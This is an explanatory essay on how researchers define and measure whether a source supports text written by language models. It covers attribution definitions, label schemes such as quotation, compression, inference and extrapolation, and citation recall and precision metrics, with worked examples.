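# Marking which parts of generated text a source supports and which go beyond it

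## What does it mean for a source to support a sentence?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search tools, often write from a source that their output should be based on, either a document the user supplies or a web page the system finds. Sometimes the source is sparse, meaning that it contains much less information than the text the model writes from it. For example, a model can turn a three-line note on a musician into a page of fluent biography. Some sentences restate the note, some combine facts in it, and some add details, true or invented, that the note lacks. All of them have the same assured tone, and nothing on the page shows which kind each one is.

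A sentence can go beyond its source by a single word. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" when its source, an encyclopaedia passage, has only the year. The subway did open in October, so "late" is correct, but the passage doesn't support it.

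A source supports a sentence when a reader who has the source could conclude that the sentence is true according to it. Researchers call the linking of generated text to its evidence "attribution", and most of the work on it is recent. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) found 134 relevant papers in a February 2025 search, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024. All of them depend on the relation of support, but the vocabulary has not settled. 75% of the papers use the language of citing, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting, with much overlap.

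### Where a sentence can come from

A model can take a statement from the source, recall it from memory, or reach it by reasoning. Model memory, which papers call parametric knowledge, is information stored during training in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model can express this knowledge without a document. An inference is a statement that the source does not make but that follows from what it contains. For example, if a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, a model can infer that he was 25 at the release, even though the passage doesn't give his age.

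The usual way to give a model sources is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. They represented the content of each passage as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A retriever turns the question into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors match it best. A second model, the generator, receives the question and the retrieved text as one input and writes the answer.

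The generator still uses its memory, however. On a set of real Google queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. A system that could only copy would have scored zero. Source and memory can also mix within a phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun" but had much less influence on the words after it. A version of the generator without retrieval completed the title when given only "The Sun". The generator seems to have taken the choice of book from the passage and the rest of the title from memory.

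The boundary between source and memory can also shift over time. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. The first copy reads retrieved passages and the second does not, while a memory module learns to push the second copy's predictions towards the first's. After this training, the system can state facts it previously had to look up. "Source" and "memory" therefore describe the role a fact plays in writing a particular answer, and the same fact can come from either.

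Schreieder and colleagues point out that a standard RAG system produces an answer without references to the passages it retrieved, so it needs a further mechanism to add citations, which are pointers from statements to sources.

### The "according to" test

The strictest account of support is logical entailment. A source entails a sentence when anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents a system for sustainable finance questions, defines a citation as correct when the system has retrieved the cited document and the statement is true in every situation where the document is true.

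Ordinary prose seldom meets that standard. Even the inference about Harrison's age needs the small assumption that "his" in the passage's phrase "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues replace logical necessity with a reader's judgement. Their definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), is still a standard reference, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) cites it as the formal account of source support. In its simplest form, the definition concerns a declarative sentence *s* that makes sense on its own, the time *t* at which someone reads it, and the passages *P* that the system offers from a larger collection. The sentence is attributable to *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

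The definition includes a time because whether a source supports a sentence can depend on the date. The full passage about Harrison gives his date of death as November 2001, so it supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" for a reader in 2021 but not for one in 2010. Whoever applies the definition chooses the level of confidence.

The ordinary reader is harder to define, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators bring different backgrounds to the task. In their example, a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and a sentence says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Someone who had never heard of the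 films could not infer the sentence from the source alone.

Researchers who use a checker, a model that decides whether a source supports a statement, have to settle such cases in the checker's instructions, and they settle them differently. *FaithLens* (2025) counts a statement as supported if the document strongly implies it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts only what the document directly supports or trivially entails, and instructs the checker to reject a statement when in doubt. The 558 minutes could well pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the meaning of "supported" depends on the rule used.

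### Why the sentence must make sense first

"According to the passage, he was 25 years old" has no definite meaning until the reader knows who "he" is. In a conversation, earlier turns usually make this clear. If the user has just asked how old Harrison was when his album came out, the reply means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Rashkin and colleagues call this self-contained paraphrase the explicature of the sentence, and they apply the "according to" test to it. If the system had instead replied "the band was The Beatles", no reader could tell which band it meant, so the sentence would have no explicature and could not be attributable to any source. Questions and commands also fall outside the definition, because they assert nothing that a source could support.

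Annotation follows the same order. In the first stage, annotators see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and answer whether they can interpret all of the information. The interface shows the source only if they say yes, and then asks whether it fully supports all of that information. Hiding the source matters because people try to make sense of what they read. An annotator who could see the source might use it to fill in a missing name, and so accept a sentence that an ordinary user couldn't interpret. In the second stage, the whole output fails if a single detail is unsupported, as with "late 1904".

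Rashkin and colleagues tested this procedure with nine trained, full-time annotators, five to each item. In one check, a model answered questions in conversation with and without the relevant passage. Annotators judged 87 to 88% of the interpretable answers attributable when the model had the passage and 22 to 25% when it didn't, so the procedure does respond to differences in support. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on support 88 to 92% of the time. The first stage, judging interpretability, was less reliable. On a sample of 50 news summaries, annotators agreed with two experts no more often than expected by chance. The published support figures count only outputs that passed this stage, so they depend on judgments that annotators make inconsistently.

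### Judging the answer together with its source

In those trials the source was given in advance. By then, other researchers were building question-answering systems that had to find and show their evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. One of the browser's commands copied an extract from the current page and stored it with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote its answer from these extracts. The references helped the people who graded the answers during training. Checking a claim against a few extracts is quicker than researching it from scratch, which often takes expertise, and it leaves graders less to disagree about.

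*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduces GopherCite, which attaches a quotation to each answer. A special syntax marks where the quotation begins and ends, and between those marks the software restricts the model to wording from the retrieved document. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions met both conditions on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation.

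In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) found the 80% hard to interpret because it rests on 115 of 307 questions; raters had skipped items among the others. They proposed a task with a fixed collection and a public procedure. The system must answer each question and point to a Wikipedia paragraph that supports the answer. Raters apply the two AIS questions to each answer and its paragraph, and the system's score is the share of questions for which a majority of raters judge the answer attributable.

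Earlier tests had compared the answer alone with a stored correct answer. The change of target altered which systems looked best, as the results of Bohnet and colleagues for their strongest system of each type show:

| How the system works | Answer matches the stored one | Raters find the answer attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers from them | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Answers from memory, then looks for a passage | 49.5% | 55.6% |
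| Generates an answer and a page address from memory | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The order reverses partly because some of the stored answers were out of date or covered only one of several valid replies. The raters also answered a different kind of question, one that did not concern whether the answer was true. Bohnet and colleagues count that as an advantage, since factual accuracy is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims.

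### Supported falsehoods and unsupported truths

Support is a relation between a statement and a text, so a source can support a false statement. Rashkin and colleagues therefore told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct. Under the GopherCite instructions, by contrast, raters were not to count an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Raters still marked some false answers as supported, such as GopherCite's reply that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", which quoted a page about the company's slogan. A strict reader could object that the page reports the slogan without asserting that anybody grows wings. WebGPT gave a clearer example of a false answer backed by a source when it said that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues attributed the error to quoting from highly unreliable sources.

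On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues attribute this partly to the format, which requires the system to quote a source. Few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the system can find a quote for the false answer more easily than for the true one.

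Conversely, a true statement can lack support. Rashkin and colleagues examined a person's reply to the question of which musical contains "You'll Never Walk Alone". The reply named the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is correct, but the source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical without giving a year, so the reply fails the test. The date is an extrapolation, meaning a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, whether it is true, guessed or invented.

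How often extrapolations are true depends on the writer. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues found that over 90% of the outside material in machine-written news summaries was wrong (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020). A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung reported that much of what such systems add is factual (*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, 2021). Both studies tested models several generations old, so neither is a reliable guide to the rate today. People extrapolate too. Rashkin and colleagues found that only 54% of the interpretable human-written news summaries they examined were attributable to the article, partly because journalists had assumed readers had some background knowledge. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are factual and improve the summary. That seems right,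 but readers need to see where the additions are to know which sentences to check elsewhere.

### Two questions about every citation

Citation correctness concerns whether the cited source supports the statement. Citation faithfulness requires both that support and that the source influenced the model in writing the statement.

A source can support a sentence without having influenced it. The systems of Bohnet and colleagues that answered from memory and searched afterwards satisfied raters on 55.6% of questions, although a passage found later cannot have influenced the answer. Attaching a source that seems to fit after writing the statement is called post-rationalisation. A source can also influence a sentence that it does not support. One summariser that Maynez and colleagues tested wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that describes Khan only as another candidate's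 likely main rival. The name very probably came from the article, but the article does not support the claim that Khan was a former mayor.

A reader can determine whether a source supports a sentence by reading both. Reading them doesn't show whether the model used the source, because it could have produced the same sentence and citation either way. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite's training does nothing to ensure that a quotation reflects why the model made its claim. Asking the model is not enough either, because it can leave out a source that influenced its answer or name one that did not, two errors that *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes.

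## What lies between "supported" and "unsupported"?

The "according to" test ends in a yes or a no, but statements pass and fail it for very different reasons. Take an invented example. A model receives one entry from an English parish's burial register for 1742: "Mar. 3. Buried Anne Holt, widow. Fee 2s." From this the model writes six statements:

- (a) "The register calls her 'Anne Holt, widow'." This is a quotation, because the same words stand in the source.
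- (b) "She was buried on 3 March 1742 for two shillings." This is compression. The model joins the year of the register to the day and the fee, and writes out the abbreviations.
- (c) "She had outlived her husband." This is an inference. The entry doesn't mention a husband, but a widow is a woman whose husband has died.
- (d) "English parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538." This is a true addition from memory. Thomas Cromwell issued the order that year, but the entry contains nothing about it.
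- (e) "The low fee suggests she was poor." This conclusion needs unstated assumptions, namely that two shillings was a low fee and that low fees went with poverty.
- (f) "She left three children." This is an invention.

The source supports (a), (b) and (c), while (d), (e) and (f) are extrapolations. A yes-or-no label shows that division but not how the extrapolations differ from each other. A reader can confirm (d) in a history of parish registers, can argue about (e), and would need other records, if any survive, to check (f).

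The supported statements differ too. A reader can check (a) at a glance, but (b) may leave the reader with the wrong year even though the model has restated the source correctly. English registers of the period usually began the year on 25 March, so a burial on 3 March in the register for 1742 took place in what a modern reader would call March 1743.

### The steps behind a "yes"

Researchers have mostly classified the ways a statement can fail, but Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue for classifying the ways a source can support it. They gave four commercial systems a short report on a fictional company, Acme Corporation, and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The four replies differed, though all would count as supported. One system repeated the figure, "$847.2 million". Another included the words around it, "Total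 revenue reached $847.2 million". A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth replied "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million", which fits the question best but treats "revenue" as the same thing as "total revenue", though the user may have meant something else.

Questions that call for judgement involve more hidden steps. To answer "Is Acme doing well?", a system must decide what counts as evidence, perhaps the growth rate or a phrase such as "strong performance", and choose a standard for doing well. Even when the source is trivial, the steps can depend on the question. Given "The cat sat on the mat", a system can answer "What did the cat sit on?" by quoting, but it needs the background fact that cats are animals to answer "Did an animal sit on the mat?"

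Sarkar and colleagues argue that readers seldom have time to examine every claim, so they need to know which ones to prioritize. A "supported" label could even discourage readers from asking how the source supports the claim. Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose labels for different kinds of support, starting from the ideas of two philosophers.

Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that connects them, with optional parts such as a qualifier. In statement (e), the fee is the grounds, Anne Holt's poverty is the claim, and "suggests" is a qualifier. The unstated warrant is that a low fee points to poverty. In (c), the warrant is just the meaning of "widow". In Toulmin's scheme, then, the two statements differ in their warrants, which a model usually leaves out.

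Paul Grice explained that listeners assume speakers are being cooperative, and so take them to mean more than they literally say. He called this extra meaning conversational implicature. A reader of "Fee 2s." will probably assume that somebody paid the two shillings, although the entry records only the charge. Such content has some basis in the source, although the source doesn't strictly entail it.

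The paper is a workshop proposal and reports no experiment. The four Acme replies illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. The authors have not yet built the taxonomy or tested it with annotators or readers. Their worry about the effect of a "supported" label is plausible but untested.

### What "extrapolatory" merges

Other researchers have divided "unsupported" into separate categories instead. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, a framework in which a checker gives each statement one of three labels. A statement is attributable if the reference fully supports it, contradictory if it conflicts with the reference, and extrapolatory if the reference lacks the information to judge it.

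In their examples, Microsoft's search engine New Bing gave Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31% but cited a page with the figure 3.81%, which is a contradiction. It also reported that the highest average price of regular petrol in the United States in 2022 was $6.34 a gallon, in California. The cited passage gave a national average of $4.865 and no Californian price, so that answer was extrapolatory. The distinction is useful because a reader should drop or correct the unemployment figure but could look for the petrol price elsewhere.

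Similar schemes are still in use. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles that a model writes from memory, labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". It instructs the checker not to mark a claim as refuted merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without that rule, a checker can count gaps in the evidence as factual errors and overstate the rate of false claims.

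All three of the extrapolations about Anne Holt would receive the label "extrapolatory". The label also covers other kinds of cases in the training data, which Yue and colleagues assembled largely by relabelling older datasets. They applied it to health claims that fact-checkers had rated "unproven" or a "mixture". Another example pairs the correct statement that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side with a useless reference, an article about the letter thorn, an old character of the English alphabet.

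One of their conversions conflicts with the definition. For the summaries that Cao, Dong and Cheung had examined, the conversion labels true additions extrapolatory but false additions contradictory, the same label it gives to conflicts with the article. "She left three children" would then be contradictory if a historian knew that Anne Holt had none, although the written definition would make it extrapolatory because the register has no information about children. A checker trained on both kinds of example has to learn that "contradictory" can mean either that a claim conflicts with the source or that it is false.

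A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), replaces "extrapolatory" with "insufficient" and "irrelevant", which separates references that give too little support from those on another subject. However finely the labels are divided, though, distinguishing the true statement about 1538 from the invented children requires evidence from outside the register, because the register neither confirms nor contradicts either one.

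### Quotation, compression and inference in TROVE

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), short for "text provenance", has the most developed labels for supported text. Its task is to trace each sentence of a text to its source sentences and label each link. A quotation copies all or part of a source sentence, a compression paraphrases or summarises the source, and an inference follows logically from one or more source sentences. "Others" covers the rest, such as a sentence that negates its source. One sentence can have several links with different labels.

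Zhu and colleagues drew their texts from three public collections of summaries and answers in English and Chinese, based on news, government reports, scientific papers, meetings and dialogues. For each sentence, three search methods each retrieved ten possible source sentences. From the candidates that at least two methods found, OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the real sources and suggested a relation. Eight graduate students then corrected GPT-4o's output and searched the documents for sources it had missed. They spent about 510 hours on 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences.

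The researchers gave a tenth of the examples to different annotators and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Depending on the language and the number of documents, agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on which sentences were the sources and 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of relation. The annotators therefore agreed less on how a sentence used its source than on where it came from. They all started from GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have raised their agreement.

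Models also did worse at identifying the relation than at finding the sources. Of the 11 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when a search step had first narrowed the candidates. Its F1 score, which penalises both omissions and false matches and has a maximum of 100, was about 65 for finding sources and 39 for relations. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o mislabelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression and labelled only 299 correctly. A reader who relied on those labels would often believe that the text merely shortened the source when it was actually inferred from it.

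These models are old, but the order of difficulty persists in newer ones. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce such labels as it writes. In its tests, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, quotation was again the easiest and inference much harder.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. GPT-4o first chose among ten finer labels, which the researchers then merged. The merged "quotation" category includes paraphrase, although the formal definition puts paraphrase under compression, so a sentence labelled as a quotation may not share the source's wording. "Inference" includes "expansion", which the instructions define as elaborating on the source or adding new details. By that definition, the three children could count as an inference from Anne Holt's burial. Other instructions required every element of the sentence to have a counterpart in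 the source, which should rule the children out.

The data cannot show how annotators would settle that conflict. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains no hallucinations (content that a model makes up) because they used existing texts rather than generating new ones. Their scheme has no proper place for details that are added from memory or invented. Because each label belongs to a link between two sentences, a detail without a source has no link to label. If a model wrote "Anne Holt, a poor widow, was buried on 3 March 1742", the links to the register could all be right while the word "poor" went unmarked.

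### When does an extrapolation become an inference?

A checker's instructions can rely on the distinction between inference and extrapolation without defining it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for models that act as judges, contains a prompt that allows "reasonable inferences" but not "unsupported extrapolation", without defining either term.

Sarkar and colleagues observe that almost any inference can be described as needing a tacit premise. Almost any extrapolation can also be turned into an inference by supplying a premise. Let *D* be the source and *s* any statement that doesn't follow from it. If we add the premise "if *D* is true, then *s* is true", *s* follows from the two together. For example, adding "Every widow buried in this parish left three children" turns the invention about Anne Holt into a valid deduction. Since some premise will always complete the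 argument, the line between inference and extrapolation has to depend on which premises a reader should grant.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, offer an exact rule. They add a second body of information, *E*, which stands for knowledge of the world. It excludes knowledge of the language, which they treat as part of reading any document. Leaving aside contradictions and sentences with no factual content, their definitions are:

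- A sentence is explicitly supported if *D* implies it and every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent in *D*.
- It is implicitly supported if *D* implies it but some part of it has no such equivalent.
- It is "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not imply it but *D* and *E* together do.
- It is fabricated if even *D* and *E* together do not imply it.

The claim that Anne Holt outlived her husband is implicitly supported, because inferring it from the entry requires only knowing what a word means. The paper's example of an Out-Dependent sentence is a summary's claim that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article mentions only that he first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. Only readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives the jacket, as golf followers do, can infer the claim from the article. Annotators had to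 cite a reliable web page for the missing fact. This requirement rules out the trick with the three children, because no such page would support the premise.

Two graduate students applied these rules to 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. They found 13% implicitly supported and 9% Out-Dependent, so more than a fifth of the sentences fell between plain restatement and fabrication. The models that Ding and colleagues tested as checkers missed many Out-Dependent sentences, mostly labeling them as supported. The researchers suggest that these models may not detect when they fill a gap with knowledge from training.

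A weakness of the rule is that it gives the same label to statements that the source supports to very different degrees. The statement about 1538 is Out-Dependent because world knowledge alone implies it, although the register contributes nothing to it. The Nicklaus sentence is also Out-Dependent, although the article supplies nearly all of it. A reader needs one missing fact to accept the Nicklaus sentence, but a completely different source to accept the statement about 1538.

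The rule also fits poorly with conclusions that are only likely. Even if a historian showed that poor families in the parish usually paid less, Anne Holt's poverty would be only probable. People disagree about such cases. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied pairs of texts that 100 people had each judged for entailment. In one pair, a speaker remarks that something is absurd and Sir James nods. Sixty-three people judged it to follow that Sir James thinks it absurd, 35 thought the text left it open, and two saw a contradiction. Such probable conclusions were the most frequent source of disagreement in the larger of the study's two samples, accounting on their own for 29% of the items. Better instructions would remove only some of this disagreement, since *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) attributes much of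 what Jiang and de Marneffe found to ambiguity in the language itself.

Models produce many conclusions of this kind. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) calls them circumstantial inferences. In one chat, Greg and Betsy argue about who can fetch Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary describes Johnny as "their son", though neither of them calls him that. The paper draws on Grice's principle that speakers leave out what both already know, so two parents would have no need to mention that Johnny is their son. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by the language models GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of the errors in summaries by the older summariser BART. These shares are out of date, but the increase matters because a plausible conclusion is harder to spot than a garbled sentence.

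The harm from a wrong guess depends on the setting. Ferracane and colleagues contrast a guess about family ties with an equally loose one in a summary of a medical consultation, which concludes from talk of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

A workable rule is to call a statement an inference only when the source and the ordinary meaning of words are enough to support it, and otherwise to state the extra premise it needs. Statement (e) would then become "If two shillings was a low fee, and low fees usually went with poverty, she was probably poor." Stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, but it lets a reader who knows about burial fees reject them.

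The definitions discussed so far sort the six statements as follows:

| Statement | Yes or no | Yue and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Anne Holt, widow" | Supported | Attributable | Quotation | Explicitly supported |
| (b) Date and fee | Supported | Attributable | Compression | Explicitly supported |
| (c) Outlived her husband | Supported | Attributable | Inference | Implicitly supported |
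| (d) Registers since 1538 | Unsupported | Extrapolatory | No label fits | Out-Dependent |
| (e) Probably poor | Unsupported | Extrapolatory | Inference, read loosely | Out-Dependent or fabricated |
| (f) Three children | Unsupported | Extrapolatory | No label fits | Fabricated |

### A few coarse labels or many fine ones?

Sarkar and colleagues propose two tests for any set of labels. Trained annotators must be able to tell the labels apart, and the differences must matter to the people who use them.

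Percent agreement can make a scheme with fewer labels look more reliable than it is, because a high percentage on a yes-or-no question can hide weak agreement. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two annotators with a background in fact-checking judged 100 statements that a model had extracted from articles. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a statement made sense on its own, but only 58% of the time on which of four types of evidence it was. Most statements did make sense on their own, so two people who usually answered yes would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.26 for the yes-or-no question and 0.44 for the four types. The two questions concern different things, so this comparison doesn't directly test how many labels to use.

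Binary support labels can also be wrong, mostly when they are negative. In an audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people reviewed labels from VeriScore, an automatic checker. On claims where the two reviewers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

People can also accept a sentence that adds to its source, and a yes doesn't record the addition. Jiang and de Marneffe describe a sentence that repeats a statistic from its source and adds "said the report", which the source lacks. Of 100 people, 97 accepted it as following from the source. Only seven accepted another sentence, which added that windsurfing equipment was for hire "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers overlook additions that are not the main point of a sentence. The "late" in "late 1904" is an addition of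 this kind.

Fine distinctions can make a coarse verdict more reliable. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), annotators identified specific types of error, and the resulting yes-or-no judgements of crowd workers and experts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.86. Similarly, Ding and colleagues had annotators answer a series of smaller questions, and the software rejected any final label that conflicted with those answers. Fine labels don't help in this way if they are vague. An earlier benchmark, FaithBench, had a "questionable" class for cases where "classification may differ depending on whom you ask", and Ding and colleagues found several annotation errors connected with it.

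Labels that form a scale also help, because confusing two adjacent labels is then a smaller error. *Peerify* (2026) grades claims from peer reviews on four levels of support. Its automatic labels matched human-verified ones exactly for 90.3% of 300 claims and were within one level for 97.0%. Only 1.0% fell on the opposite side of the scale. Quotation, compression, inference and conclusions with an added premise could form a similar scale, ordered by how much the reader has to supply.

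The second test is what a reader would do differently for each label. The reader can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words, by hand or with software, which is a good reason not to label paraphrases as quotations. For compression, the reader compares the sentence with the passage. For an inference, the reader also checks the reasoning, and for a stated premise, the reader judges whether it holds. If the source has nothing on the point, the reader has to look elsewhere.

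That makes five labels, and each leads to a different action. Compression and inference are the most likely pair to merge, since GPT-4o so often mistook one for the other, but merging them would hide the step that Sarkar and colleagues want readers to examine. True additions and inventions have to share a label when the model does the marking, because a model that identified the three children as an invention should have left them out, and one that didn't would mark them as recalled from memory.

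## How is support measured, and where do the measures fail?

To check thousands of answers, researchers use software that usually works in five steps. It splits the text into statements, adds back any context each statement needs to make sense alone, finds the relevant passages, judges whether they support the statement, and combines the verdicts into a score. There is no standard method, and Schreieder and colleagues found 300 evaluation metrics in the papers they surveyed.

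### From a text to a support rate

The first choice is how much text to count as one statement. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that mostly treats each sentence as a statement. Other methods split a sentence such as "Anne Holt, a poor widow, was buried on 3 March 1742" into separate claims about her widowhood, her poverty and the date, so a checker can reject the claim that she was poor and accept the rest. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against this extra step in *ETRACER*, saying that it introduces errors and produces units that don't match how people read.

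Larger units make small errors easier to miss. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that breaks each claim into parts and checks the parts with several models. It caught 33 of 57 multi-sentence news summaries that the source article did not fully support. One of its component models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21.

A statement taken out of its paragraph can also lose its meaning. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a model read each one without its document. They discarded the statements that the model classified as ambiguous or impossible to verify in isolation, about 42% of the total, including "This is not considered overpopulation". The usual remedy is to rewrite such a statement so that it makes sense on its own. *LAQuer* (2025) does this before searching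 for evidence, and *Understanding before verifying* (2026) applies the idea to citations in scientific papers. But if the rewriting model fills in the wrong name, the checker will check a claim that isn't in the text.

Evidence is easier to find when the text already has citations, because the software can start from the cited passages instead of searching the whole source. It then has to judge whether the evidence supports the text, and support is easy to confuse with relevance. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, tells its judge model not to accept a case just because it concerns the right area of law. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, has a more lenient instruction for cases where only the title of a cited paper is available. The judge counts the paper as supporting if the title suggests that it is likely to be relevant.

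A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), software discards any quotation that isn't a continuous stretch of the cited passage, but a model must still confirm what the quotation shows. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what models can infer from public records, shows why that second check is necessary. In one test, among correct answers with word-for-word citations, the citation established the answer in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini and in 3 of 98 for Llama. One sentence cited as evidence that a company was not preparing a funding round was about last year's accounts.

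The last step turns the verdicts into a score. Let φ(*D*, *s*) be 1 if the checker finds that source *D* supports statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. For a text with *n* statements,

support rate = [φ(*D*, *s*₁) + φ(*D*, *s*₂) + … + φ(*D*, *s*ₙ)] / *n*

The score depends on what φ accepts. If φ accepts only restatement, the six statements about Anne Holt score 2 out of 6, because the quotation and the restated date and fee pass. If it also accepts inferences, the score is 3 out of 6, because the inference that she outlived her husband passes. If it also accepts true statements that the source doesn't support, the score is 4 out of 6, because the statement about the 1538 order to keep registers passes.

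Which rule to choose depends on what readers need marked. The strictest rule would mark the inference about her husband, which most readers can make for themselves. The most generous would leave the 1538 order unmarked, although nobody could find it in the register. Published metrics differ in a similar way. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses both AutoAIS, the share of sentences that the citations support, and FActScore, the share of claims that are factual. A model that has memorized many facts could score well on FActScore but badly on AutoAIS if its citations don't support its sentences.

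### Citation recall and citation precision

A support rate can be high even if the citations point to the wrong passages. Gao and colleagues therefore score citations separately. Let *C* be all the passages that a statement *s* cites, joined into one text. The statement's citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. A response's citation recall is the average over its statements.

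Citation precision concerns each citation *c*. ALCE counts *c* as irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage doesn't support the statement alone.
- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other citations support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The response's citation precision is the average score of its citations.

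Suppose passage A is the register's title page, the only place the year 1742 appears, passage B is the burial entry, and passage C lists the churchwardens. A model writes "Anne Holt was buried on 3 March 1742" and cites all three. Together they support the sentence, so its recall is 1. C is irrelevant because A and B are enough. Neither A nor B supports the sentence alone, but both count as relevant because removing either would leave the date incomplete. Two of the three citations are therefore relevant, and the precision is 2/3.

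The same rules can give odd results. If the model cites only B, both scores are 0, although B gives her name, the day and the month. If it cites two copies of the title page along with B, each copy counts as irrelevant because the other can replace it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks citations that support part of a statement.

How a measure is defined can affect a score more than which system is being scored. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored models under ALCE's definitions and under revised ones. Under the revised definitions, one GPT-3.5 system's precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3%, while its recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%. ALCE's automatic scores also agreed with human labels less often for precision (77.6%) than for recall (85.1%).

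Neither score measures whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the first retrieved passage as its answer and citing it. ALCE detects this failure only because it also scores fluency and checks the answer against known correct answers.

### How accurate are the checkers?

All these scores depend on the checker used for φ. ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters trained on pairs of texts labelled for entailment. Other researchers train small models specifically for checking. MiniCheck-7B learned from 14,000 examples in an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 that a much larger model generated. Small checkers are useful because developers may need to check huge numbers of claims, especially when the verdicts serve as a training reward. Large general-purpose models can also act as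 judges, given instructions and perhaps a few solved examples. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text.

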